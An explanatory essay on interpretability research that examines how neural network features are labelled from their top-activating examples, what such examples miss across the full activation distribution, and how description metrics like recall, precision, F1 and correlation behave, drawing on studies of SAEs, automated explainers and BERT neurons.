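# Top examples and the full distribution of evidence about neural network features

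## How researchers describe a feature from examples

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many intermediate calculations that each produce a number. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. One common method is to pick a number, find the few inputs that make it highest, and ask what they have in common. If they are all photographs of dogs, the researcher labels the number "dog". That label may well be right about the photographs the researcher looked at, but those are a handful out of thousands or millions, and the number may be almost as high for inputs that have nothing to do with dogs.

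### Features and activations

A *feature* is a single number inside the network whose meaning someone wants to know. It can be the output of one neuron (the network's basic unit), a direction (a weighted sum of many neurons' outputs), or one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train to find such numbers. Some papers contrast "features" with neurons, but researchers interpret all of these numbers in much the same way, so the broader definition is more convenient.

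A feature's *activation* is its value on a given input. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the feature has an activation at every token. An *activating context* is a piece of text or an image on which the activation is above zero, or above a stated threshold. The feature's *activation distribution* is how often each level of activation occurs when the model processes a whole corpus, which is a large collection of text or images. When the activating contexts are ranked by activation and split into ten equal groups, each group is a *decile*. The *top examples* are the few inputs with the highest activations, usually far fewer than the top decile contains.

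*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature in a small language model that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, roughly 600 times its ordinary share. That percentage rises with the feature's activation, from 25% where it is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Someone who read only the top examples would therefore describe the feature as "Arabic script", which fits nearly all of those examples. But about one in five of all the active tokens is something else, almost always at a lower activation. Some of these other tokens may not indicate a second meaning. For a similar feature that responds to Hebrew, the researchers attributed much of the mismatch at strong activations to spaces and punctuation, which their automatic test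 for Hebrew characters didn't count.

### Why one feature can have several meanings

The researchers chose the Arabic feature because it is a clear case. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to two or more unrelated concepts. Bricken and colleagues give the classic example of a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also describe a neuron in their own language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

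A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own weighted combination of neurons. This works fairly well because most concepts are absent from most inputs, so they seldom interfere with each other. A single neuron then belongs to many combinations, so it seems to respond to a jumble of concepts.

Superposition can't be the only reason neurons have several meanings, as a toy calculation by the same researchers shows. Take a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common patterns, A to D, each calling for a different next token. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, a penalty for bad predictions. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln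 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The second loss is lower, so training favors a neuron with two meanings even though nothing here is in superposition.

A feature can also be *context-dependent*, appearing to mean different things in different corpora or surroundings. Researchers studying the language model BERT discovered this when they changed the corpus. This problem is separate from having a mixed set of examples, because each corpus can yield a coherent set of top examples, and researchers can detect the problem only by comparing corpora.

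A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to get units with one meaning each. Researchers train it to rewrite the model's internal state as a few active units out of many. In symbols, it approximates the state $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to unit $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is that unit's activation, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises activation, so most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 such units in the run they studied most closely.

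SAE units scored much higher than neurons when one author graded both without knowing which was which, using examples from all levels of activation. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the grader couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median SAE unit scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. According to the same paper, however, some polysemanticity may be hidden at low activations, which top examples don't show.

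### From corpus to description

People used to inspect neurons by hand, and for a model with hundreds of thousands of them that is hopeless. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the job to GPT-4, and most later systems follow the same outline. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give a plain account of it:

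1. Run a corpus through the model under study. The OpenAI team used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, and the model was GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 of the neurons in question.
2. Record how strongly each neuron activates on each token.
3. For each neuron, rank the excerpts by their highest single activation and keep the top five.
4. Show those five, with the activations, to an *explainer*, the language model that writes a *description*: a statement in words of what the feature responds to.
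5. Give the description alone to a *scorer*, a language model that tries to predict the feature's behaviour on other text.

For the Arabic feature, step 3 would produce five excerpts of Arabic, and step 4 would produce the words "Arabic script". These five make up one in 12,000 of the excerpts the model processed, and they are the explainer's only source of information about the neuron.

The layout of the examples also makes some difference. The original prompt listed every token beside its activation. Lee and colleagues replaced this with ordinary text followed by a list of the strongest tokens, which cut the prompt to less than half its length. They then rated the descriptions without knowing which method had produced them. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4, there was almost no gain.

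Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a larger system for SAE units in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and showed the explainer 40 examples per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. This was too little text for some purposes. In one SAE with 131,000 units, an average of 30% per layer activated no more than 200 times and 15% never activated, though such units may activate often on a different corpus.

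Their prompt instructs the explainer to keep the description short and pass over uninformative examples. It also includes the instruction "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." This is sensible if the feature has one meaning. If the feature is polysemantic, with three meanings for example, the explainer has to find a phrase that covers all three or leave some out. A second meaning can therefore be lost in the explanation as well as in the choice of examples.

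The explainer can't read every activating context, so a researcher who doesn't want only the top ones usually picks some at random. Each random selection from the same pool is a *draw*. Two draws contain different examples, so they may lead to different descriptions even when nothing else has changed.

### Scoring the description

A description of a feature can have low recall or low precision. *Recall*, also called coverage, is the share of activating contexts that the description fits. *Precision* is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the feature. Counted by tokens, "Arabic script" has a recall of 81%. Its precision is below 100% because the feature stays off for some Arabic tokens, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different SAE unit fires instead. Precision would be much higher if counted by passages, since a passage of Arabic contains many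 other tokens that can activate the feature.

"Sensitivity" means different things in different papers. Paulo and colleagues treat the description as a detector of the feature's activity, so they use the word for recall. Bricken and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of Arabic, so they use it for how often the feature is on when Arabic is present, which is precision in the sense above. Both usages are correct, but "specificity" changes meaning too, so a reader comparing papers has to check whether the description or the feature is treated as the detector.

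Three scores recur in the literature:

- The **simulation score** is the correlation between the feature's true activations and those that a scorer predicts, token by token, from the description.
- The **detection score** measures how well a scorer, given only the description, tells activating contexts from non-activating ones.
- The **fuzzing score** measures how well a scorer, shown contexts with certain tokens marked, can tell whether the marks are on tokens that activate the feature.

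A description can score well on fuzzing and poorly on detection. Paulo and colleagues report a feature described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a few more words about tone. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance when half the contexts are activating. The description identifies the right kind of word, but that kind of word appears in almost any sentence. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted particular contexts, their ratings agreed best with fuzzing (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). With an open model as scorer, the cheapest form of simulation costs about $3,600 per 100,000 features, while detection costs under $600.

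All of these scores depend on which contexts are used. Simulation scoring usually mixes top examples with random text. An SAE unit is inactive on nearly all random text, so, as Bricken and colleagues point out, the test mostly measures whether the scorer can tell the feature's largest activations from zero. A description that leaves out the middle and bottom of the distribution can pass easily. When OpenAI announced that over 1,000 of the 307,200 GPT-2 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, it carefully interpreted this to mean that the descriptions account for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

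Precision also depends on how the test contexts are sampled. Suppose a feature is active in 0.1% of contexts, and its description fits all of those plus 1% of the non-activating ones. In a test with 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts, precision is about 99%. Over the whole corpus it is about 9%, because non-activating contexts outnumber activating ones by about a thousand to one. Balanced tests are fine for comparing descriptions, but their precision figures don't apply to ordinary text.

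### Why top examples became the default

Top examples are easy to collect. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that researchers can record every neuron in a network at the same time. To find the top five inputs for each neuron, a program needs to store only the best five so far. The pattern also tends to be obvious in top examples, where the feature is strongest, while a random example from low in the distribution is often puzzling.

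There is also a theoretical reason to focus on top examples. Bricken and colleagues argue that large activations have larger effects on the model's predictions, so interpreting them correctly matters most. The argument is strong for their one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is close to linear, but they admit that it rests on conjecture for deeper models. Even where it holds, it applies only to single activations. If weak activations are far more common than strong ones, their combined effect could still be large.

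Researchers still describe features from their top examples in new systems. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built a monitor at the bank Barclays that reads SAE units just before an AI agent acts, and estimates whether the agent needs an external tool and how risky its next step is. To make the monitor's warnings auditable, they had a language model label selected units by summarising their top examples, with results such as "password creation, security management". They then checked that each label matched the strongest activating contexts. This check can catch a careless summary, but it can't reveal a second meaning among weaker activations. They say that the labels are not definitive names, but an auditor reviewing a flagged decision will still use the label to interpret it, and the activation that raised the flag may have been much weaker than those in the top examples.

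Vision researchers also describe neurons from their top examples by default. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) caption the images that activate a neuron most and ask GPT-3.5 for a label of one to five words that represents "most, not necessarily all" of what the captions share. Crowd workers preferred these labels to those of three rival methods about half the time, but the workers, too, saw only the top ten images. The researchers write that leaving out lower activations may keep their method from getting a full picture of a neuron, that all existing methods share this problem, and that they know of no good solution.

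Some methods describe a feature using more than its top activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cites one from vision, Clustered Compositional Explanations, which aims to explain more than a neuron's highest activations. Paulo and colleagues sample from the whole distribution for about $200 per million features, so cost is now little reason to use only top examples. Many researchers worry that descriptions based on top examples are incomplete. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that when a feature is even mildly polysemantic and one meaning dominates, descriptions based on activations almost always recover only the dominant meaning. It remains to ask what else these descriptions miss and whether showing the explainer other examples helps.

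## What top examples can and cannot show in principle

When researchers rank contexts by activation and keep the top few, they see whichever concept activates the feature most strongly. How often each concept activates the feature has little effect on what they see. This follows from arithmetic alone, so a hypothetical feature is enough to show it.

### A feature for legal text and recipes

Suppose a feature responds to two kinds of text in a corpus of a million contexts. It activates on 1,000 legal contexts, with activations spread evenly from 5 to 10, and on 9,000 recipes, with activations spread evenly from 0 to 6. No recipe exceeds 6, but 800 of the legal contexts do, so the top 800 contexts are all legal. A researcher could read several hundred of them without seeing a recipe. But recipes make up 90% of the activating contexts. They also account for 78% of the total activation, because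 9,000 recipes averaging 3 add up to 27,000, while 1,000 legal contexts averaging 7.5 add up to 7,500.

The description "legal text" therefore fits every top example but has a recall of 10%. Its precision may be poor too. If the corpus holds 4,000 legal contexts, the feature is off for 3,000 of them and precision is 25%. The top examples can't show this because they never include contexts where the feature is off.

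It would make no difference if recipes were far more common. In a larger corpus with nine million activating recipes and the same 1,000 legal contexts, the top 800 would still all be legal. Real activations don't usually stop at a sharp ceiling like this, but much the same thing happens when they tail off gradually. Say the activations for each concept follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average for legal text is higher by $\Delta$. At activation $t$, the ratio of legal contexts to recipes is

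$$\frac{N_{\text{legal}}}{N_{\text{recipes}}}\; e^{\Delta (t-m)},$$

where the $N$s are the numbers of activating contexts and $m$ is the midpoint between the two averages. The numbers contribute a fixed factor, while the exponential keeps growing with $t$. If the averages are 2 apart, making recipes nine times as common as legal text raises the level at which legal text takes over by only $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9 \approx 1.1$. Making them a thousand times as common raises it by about 3.5.

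A concept whose activations have a lower average but a wider spread can fill the top examples, because these come only from the upper tail. If two concepts have similar upper tails, the top examples will show both. So a mix of unrelated concepts in the top examples is good evidence that a feature is polysemantic, but finding only one concept there is weak evidence that it isn't.

If $k$ top examples all fit a description, that proves only that the description's recall is at least $k/N$, where $N$ is the number of activating contexts. For 20 examples out of 10,000, that is 0.2%. Twenty randomly chosen activating contexts that all fit would be much stronger evidence, because if recall were 86% or less, all 20 would fit less than 5% of the time.

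### How many random examples are enough

Random examples can miss a rare meaning. For the invented feature, each random activating context has a 90% chance of being a recipe, so a sample of 20 has a $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, chance of including no legal text.

Taking two examples from each decile does better than plain random sampling. The top decile is about 82% legal, the second 12%, the third 6%, and the others contain no legal text. The chance of drawing no legal examples is $0.18^2 \times 0.88^2 \times 0.94^2$, or about 2%. Both methods yield two legal examples on average, but the number varies less with deciles. If the second meaning is equally common in every decile, the two methods perform equally well.

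Suppose 10% of a feature's activating contexts are legal text, and a reader sees two examples from each one-unit interval of the activation scale between 0 and 10. About eight of the 20 examples would be legal text, so the reader would notice it but think it far more common than it is.

The number of random examples needed for a given meaning is easy to work out. If the meaning has a share $p$ of the activating contexts, $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. To keep that below some small $\delta$, take logarithms of $(1-p)^n \le \delta$ and divide by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

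$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

To have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a meaning that makes up 5% of the distribution, a random sample needs $n = 59$ examples. It needs 29 for a 10% meaning and 299 for a 1% meaning, or roughly $3/p$ for a meaning with frequency $p$. If the 40 examples that Paulo and colleagues show their explainer were purely random, they would miss a 5% meaning about 13% of the time.

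The formula requires independent draws in which every activating context is equally likely. Passages from the same website tend to resemble each other, so 59 contexts from a handful of sites may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller independent sample. The formula also covers only the corpus in use, so sampling cannot reveal a meaning that the corpus lacks. This is a problem for context-dependent features like those in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021).

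Another assumption is that a reader can recognise a meaning from one example, but a lone recipe among legal texts could look like an accident. A reader needs 93 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing a 5% meaning at least twice. Finding several such meanings also takes more examples. For three meanings, replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/3$ gives 80 examples, which is enough for a 95% chance of seeing them all. Even with 59 examples per feature, a survey of 1,000 features that each have a 5% second meaning would miss that meaning in about 48 of them.

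Measuring how common a meaning is takes a larger sample than finding it. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive error bounds for several of the scores that researchers use. For a simple proportion, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. To estimate recall to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, this calls for 185 random activating contexts, and to within 5 points, 738. These are worst-case figures, and fewer will often do.

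The same bound applies to precision, where $n$ is the number of contexts that fit the description. (Yan and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall".) Legal text makes up 0.4% of the invented corpus, so collecting 185 legal contexts by random sampling would mean reading about 46,000 contexts. The amount of reading required is a large part of why studies so often leave precision out.

### What a rating of the top examples measures

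Researchers often test a feature's description by showing people the top inputs and asking whether the description fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this procedure measures only recall, and only on those inputs.

Their framework reduces an evaluation to two lists with one entry per input. One list holds the feature's activations. The other holds numbers between 0 and 1 for how well the description fits each input. These numbers might come from human raters, existing labels or a language model. A metric is a formula that turns the two lists into a score. The researchers fit 19 existing methods, including OpenAI's simulation score, into this scheme, which lets them compare the formulas directly.

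For ratings of top inputs, let $A_i$ be 1 if input $i$ is in the top group and 0 otherwise, and let $C_i$ be 1 if at least half the raters say the description fits. The score is

$$\frac{\sum_i A_i C_i}{\sum_i A_i}.$$

This score is recall with "activating" redefined as "in the top group". $A_i$ is zero outside the group, so raters' judgments of other inputs would not affect the score, and nobody has to label the rest of the corpus. For the same reason, the score does not depend on what the feature does at lower activations or on how many inputs fit the description without activating the feature.

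Recall depends heavily on the cutoff for the top group. "Legal text" has a recall of 100% if the top group starts at an activation of 6, and 10% if it includes every activating context. A published recall figure is hard to interpret without the cutoff.

Oikarinen and colleagues use six images to show why neither recall nor precision is enough on its own to test a description of a neuron. The images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates only on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet". "Animal" is too generic because it also fits the other three images, but it still has perfect recall. "Dog" has perfect precision, even though it is too specific and misses the cat.

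They argue that most real failures are descriptions that are too specific or too generic. A description is too specific if it gives only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron, and too generic if it says "bird" when the neuron responds only to flying birds. "Legal text" has both faults, because it leaves out the recipes that activate the feature and includes 3,000 legal contexts on which the feature is off.

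### Which metrics can detect a bad description

Two tests check whether a metric detects these failures. Both start with a description known to suit a neuron. The Missing Labels test makes the description too specific by removing a random half of the inputs from the set it fits. The Extra Labels test makes it too generic by adding random inputs until that set doubles in size. The score should fall in both tests. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in trained networks and in simulations of neurons that match a concept perfectly.

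They tried 18 metrics on vision and language models. The table gives the trained-network results for the metrics most relevant here. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of inputs that both activate the feature and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of these. AUC is the chance that a random activating input fits the description better than a random non-activating one, with ties counting half. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

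| Metric | Neurons whose score fell, Missing Labels | Neurons whose score fell, Extra Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Correlation, half top inputs and half random | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

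Cosine similarity also passes, but adding the same constant to every activation makes it unreliable, so the researchers recommend correlation instead. The metrics in the table that had passed did so again when the researchers replaced the random deletions and additions with real subcategories and supercategories of image classes.

Most of the failures occur because features are rarely active. If a feature matches its concept perfectly and is active on a share $\gamma$ of inputs, doubling the number of positive labels cuts F1 by a third and IoU by half, whatever $\gamma$ is. Accuracy falls by only $\gamma$, because nearly all inputs neither activate the feature nor fit the description, and these count as correct. AUC falls by about 0.08 if the feature is active on 10% of inputs, but by only 0.0008 if it is active on 0.1%. Many SAE units are active on 0.1% of inputs or fewer.

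Rarity also explains the last row, where the test used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. This matters because simulation scores usually rely on this kind of sample. If a feature is active on 0.1% of inputs, the extra labels cover another 0.1% or so, and 25 random inputs have only about a 2.5% chance of including one of those. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "stop" gets a high simulation score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found a fairly low F1 for 300 descriptions of GPT-2 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the sampling.

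Detection and fuzzing scores have a similar weakness if all the non-activating contexts are random. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) examined a feature for "search" and related words. Its description had perfect scores on both, yet the feature was off for several instances of those words, including some in passages that activated it elsewhere. The researchers suggest that non-activating contexts chosen to resemble the activating ones might have exposed this mismatch.

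### Comparing the metrics as measures of coverage

Most alternatives to recall combine it with precision, and the choice of measure can change which description scores best. Suppose the invented corpus contains 12,000 recipes, 9,000 of which activate the feature. Suppose also that a broad description, "rules and instructions", fits 100,000 contexts, including all 10,000 that activate the feature.

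| Description | Recall, top 800 | Recall, all | Precision | F1 | IoU | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 100% | 10% | 25% | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Recipes | 0% | 90% | 75% | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Legal text or recipes | 100% | 100% | 63% | 0.77 | 0.63 | >0.99 | 0.67 |
| Rules and instructions | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

Recall over all activating contexts is low for "legal text", but it is perfect for "rules and instructions", even though nine in ten contexts that fit that description don't activate the feature. AUC doesn't reveal this problem either, since it is about as high for "rules and instructions" as for "recipes". Accuracy is even less useful, because it would be 98.8% for "legal text" and 99.0% for a description that fitted nothing.

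F1 and IoU always rank descriptions in the same order, because $\text{F1} = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. Both handle the broad description correctly. But both are higher for "recipes" than for "legal text or recipes", even though the feature also responds to legal text. Adding a separate meaning to a description raises F1 only if the precision of the new part is more than half the current F1. Legal text has a precision of 25%, which is below the required 41% (half of 0.82). Someone choosing descriptions by F1 would therefore drop a genuine meaning because the feature responds to only some legal text.

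Correlation ranks these two descriptions in the opposite order. It uses the actual activations, which are high in legal contexts, so including those contexts raises the correlation despite the false positives. Correlation is therefore a good measure of how well a description predicts the feature, but a poor measure of the share of contexts covered, because a meaning that activates the feature weakly could be common and still contribute little to the correlation.

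A metric that passes both tests can still give misleading scores if its cutoff is badly chosen. F1 and IoU need a rule for which inputs count as active. If only activations above 6 count, F1 rises to 0.33 for "legal text", falls to 0.10 for "legal text or recipes" and falls to zero for "recipes". The Missing Labels test can't detect this problem because it deletes labels at random, which removes strong and weak activations alike.

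Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons whose meaning they already knew, mostly in the final layer of a classifier. They measured how reliably each metric gave correct descriptions higher scores than incorrect ones, on a scale from about 0 for guessing to 1. Correlation was the most reliable, at 0.88. Of the other metrics in the table above, AUPRC reached 0.84, F1 and IoU 0.81, and recall 0.67. Correlation computed on top and random inputs reached 0.66. The researchers caution that neurons deeper inside a network may behave differently. Each neuron they tested also had only one known meaning, so the ranking is weak evidence of how a second meaning would affect the metrics.

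The most informative figures for coverage are recall over the whole activation distribution, with the cutoff stated, and precision. F1 or correlation can summarise the two, but readers can't tell from a single number whether a description has left something out or included too much.

### The case for top examples

A defender of top examples can accept all this arithmetic and still deny that the recipes matter, because weak activations may be mostly noise. Concepts in superposition have slightly overlapping directions, so a concept unrelated to a feature can still activate it weakly. For example, if two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.1, a concept present at strength 10 adds 1 to the other feature's value. If weak activations are mostly noise of this kind, a description with a recall of 10% might correctly describe everything the feature represents, and a random sample would obscure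 this by including many accidental activations.

The argument is better for weak activations than for stronger ones. Overlap of this size could explain recipes with an activation of 1. Recipes at 5 or 6 would require a cosine of at least 0.5 for a concept of the same strength, which is hard to call slight overlap.

Strong activations might also show the feature's function most clearly. Some weak activations could be borderline cases of the same concept, such as a text about a court case that weakly activates a feature for contracts. Strong activations may also influence the model more, though this needs to be tested in experiments on trained networks. This defence of top examples is probably more convincing for SAE units than for neurons. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that SAE units have fewer unrelated meanings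 and are therefore better suited to descriptions based on top examples.

One skip-transcoder feature studied by Quirke and colleagues partly supports the defence. A skip-transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. The feature activates inside docstrings, the explanatory notes in Python code, in the top seven deciles, and in many other kinds of text in the lower ones. A description based on top examples would therefore fit about 70% of the activating contexts. The explainer, which was given examples from every decile, instead produced a description about "special characters and symbols used for various purposes", which is vaguer and arguably less useful.

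The same researchers then tried to eliminate weak activations by training versions of these networks in which each unit is either fully on or off. The average unit became easier to interpret, but the new networks also contained more units that fired extremely often, one of them on over half of all tokens, and these tended to be uninterpretable. In the smaller of two language models, the advantage disappeared when the researchers weighted each unit by how often it fired. In a single run on the larger model, the advantage remained, with a weighted fuzzing score of 0.80 against 0.66.

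They suspect that the information in the weak activations had moved into the high-frequency units, which would mean that the weak activations weren't just noise. The experiment can't settle this, because making units binary also removes the differences among strong activations, and the poorer reconstructions could come from losing either those differences or the weak activations. They also sorted binary units into groups by how interpretable they were, with about the same number of activations in each group, and switched off one group at a time. Almost all the groups mattered equally to the model's predictions, except for two highly interpretable ones that mattered more. Units that were hard to interpret therefore still affected the predictions, but this test compared whole units and didn't directly measure the effect of weak activations within a unit.

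Three measurements would help considerably to settle the question for a particular feature. One is a test of whether its weaker activations have a pattern. A researcher can write a description from the lower deciles alone, then test how well it distinguishes other contexts in those deciles from non-activating ones. If the weaker activations are random noise, the description will do no better than chance.

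We can also compare how common the pattern is among activating contexts and in the corpus. Recipes are 1.2% of the invented corpus and 90% of the activating contexts, a 75-fold difference that rules out chance but not overlap between directions. If the direction for recipes happened to lie close to the direction for legal text, recipes would activate the feature consistently even if the model made no use of that activation.

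To tell those apart, a researcher has to intervene by setting the feature to zero only where it is weakly active and checking whether the model's predictions on recipes get worse. If they do, the label "legal text" leaves out part of what the feature does. If they don't, the label may be a fair description of the feature's function despite its recall of 10%. It would still be a bad guide to what a given activation means, because an activation of 4 means the text is a recipe, whether or not the model uses that fact.

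## What lies outside the top examples in trained networks

The hypothetical feature for legal text and recipes illustrates what top examples could miss. We need measurements on trained networks to know what they miss in practice and how often.

### One neuron in several corpora

The best-known measurement comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google published in 2021. BERT is a 2018 language model whose final layer produces 768 numbers that can serve as a summary of a sentence. The researchers treated each number as a neuron. They collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. Then they looked at the ten sentences in a corpus that activated a neuron most.

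For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences started with a date and reported an event: Everton football club's talks about a new stadium, an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber, a record contract for the band Queen. In the top sentences from the novels, a character took out an object, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have reached a clear interpretation of the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

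To find out how common this is, two annotators looked at each of 87 sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
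| Top activations of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

Neurons averaged about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. There were only five to eight neuron sets from each corpus, but the gap between 80% and 14% is much too large to be chance.

The random directions are the most important part of the experiment. There is no particular reason for BERT to use a direction with random weights, yet the top sentences for these directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons. If nearly any direction has coherent top examples, finding them for a neuron is weak evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent something. The neurons' top sentences alone therefore don't establish that 80% of the neurons represent a recognisable concept.

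This may not apply to every kind of neuron. The 768 numbers are coordinates of the model's internal state, and a concept needn't line up with any one of them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, compared such coordinates with ordinary neurons in the last block of an image classifier, ViT-B/16. Their descriptions predicted the ordinary neurons' activations with an average correlation of 0.35, but the coordinates' values with only 0.15. They suggest that ordinary neurons are easier to describe because an activation function acts on each one separately.

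### Why the patterns change

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's internal space. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, so the sentences farthest along a direction in one corpus needn't resemble those farthest along it in another.

Merging the corpora wouldn't necessarily solve this. When the researchers compared the ranges of a neuron's top-ten activations in two corpora, they overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, the merged corpus's top ten would all come from one corpus and would not show the pattern found in the other. Keeping a separate list for each corpus is safer.

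Another proposed cause is that BERT puts similar sentences close together. The farthest sentences in almost any direction are then likely to be neighbours with a common topic, whether or not the direction means anything. To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with those between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two distributions overlapped by 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one ($p = 0.0004$). They conclude that the patterns come mainly from these neighbourhoods. The difference suggests that neighbourhoods contribute, but both overlaps are close to zero, so "mainly" is hard to justify.

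A few unusual sentences also appear among the top examples for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion still persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 10%.

The remaining cause is annotator error. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, so some of the patterns probably reflect the annotator more than the sentences. Annotator error can't explain why top sentences had patterns so much more often than random ones, because the annotators didn't know which were which.

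The researchers distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept:

- A *global* concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences with the concept.
- A *dataset-level* concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction along which the concept becomes more common.

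Top examples can look equally coherent in all three cases. To separate global from dataset-level concepts, the researchers used the whole range of activations. They split each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of the neuron-token pairs. If the order of the groups were random, this would happen for 1.7% of pairs.

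Only 1.9% of the pairs had a steady trend in all four corpora. Chance would produce fewer than one in ten million, so BERT has some global directions. But most trends that hold in one corpus fail in at least one other. The tokens with the most widespread trends were ordinary words such as "can", "is" and "are", which a person reading ten top sentences would hardly notice.

### Missing contexts in a modern autoencoder

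Changing the source of the examples can also change what an SAE unit appears to mean. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that investigates such units, partly by running individual tokens through the model. They applied it to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For one unit, the public website Neuronpedia had 45 activating examples, most centred on the English word "the". The researchers then tried nearly all of the model's 256,000 tokens, one at a time. Twenty-two activated the unit, and none of them appeared in the 45 examples.

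The strongest tokens were "InThe" and "inthe". Others included the Italian "nei", "nella" and "nel", which all mean "in the", and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. The unit therefore seems to respond to "in the" in several languages. Liu and colleagues point out that these tokens may well occur in Neuronpedia's corpus of 4.7 million tokens, but anyone relying on the stored examples would not have seen them.

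One of the agent's descriptions mentioned only the Italian words, and it got a perfect score. All the test prompts that matched the description activated the unit, and none of the similar prompts that didn't match activated it. Neither check measures recall, so ignoring the English examples didn't lower the score.

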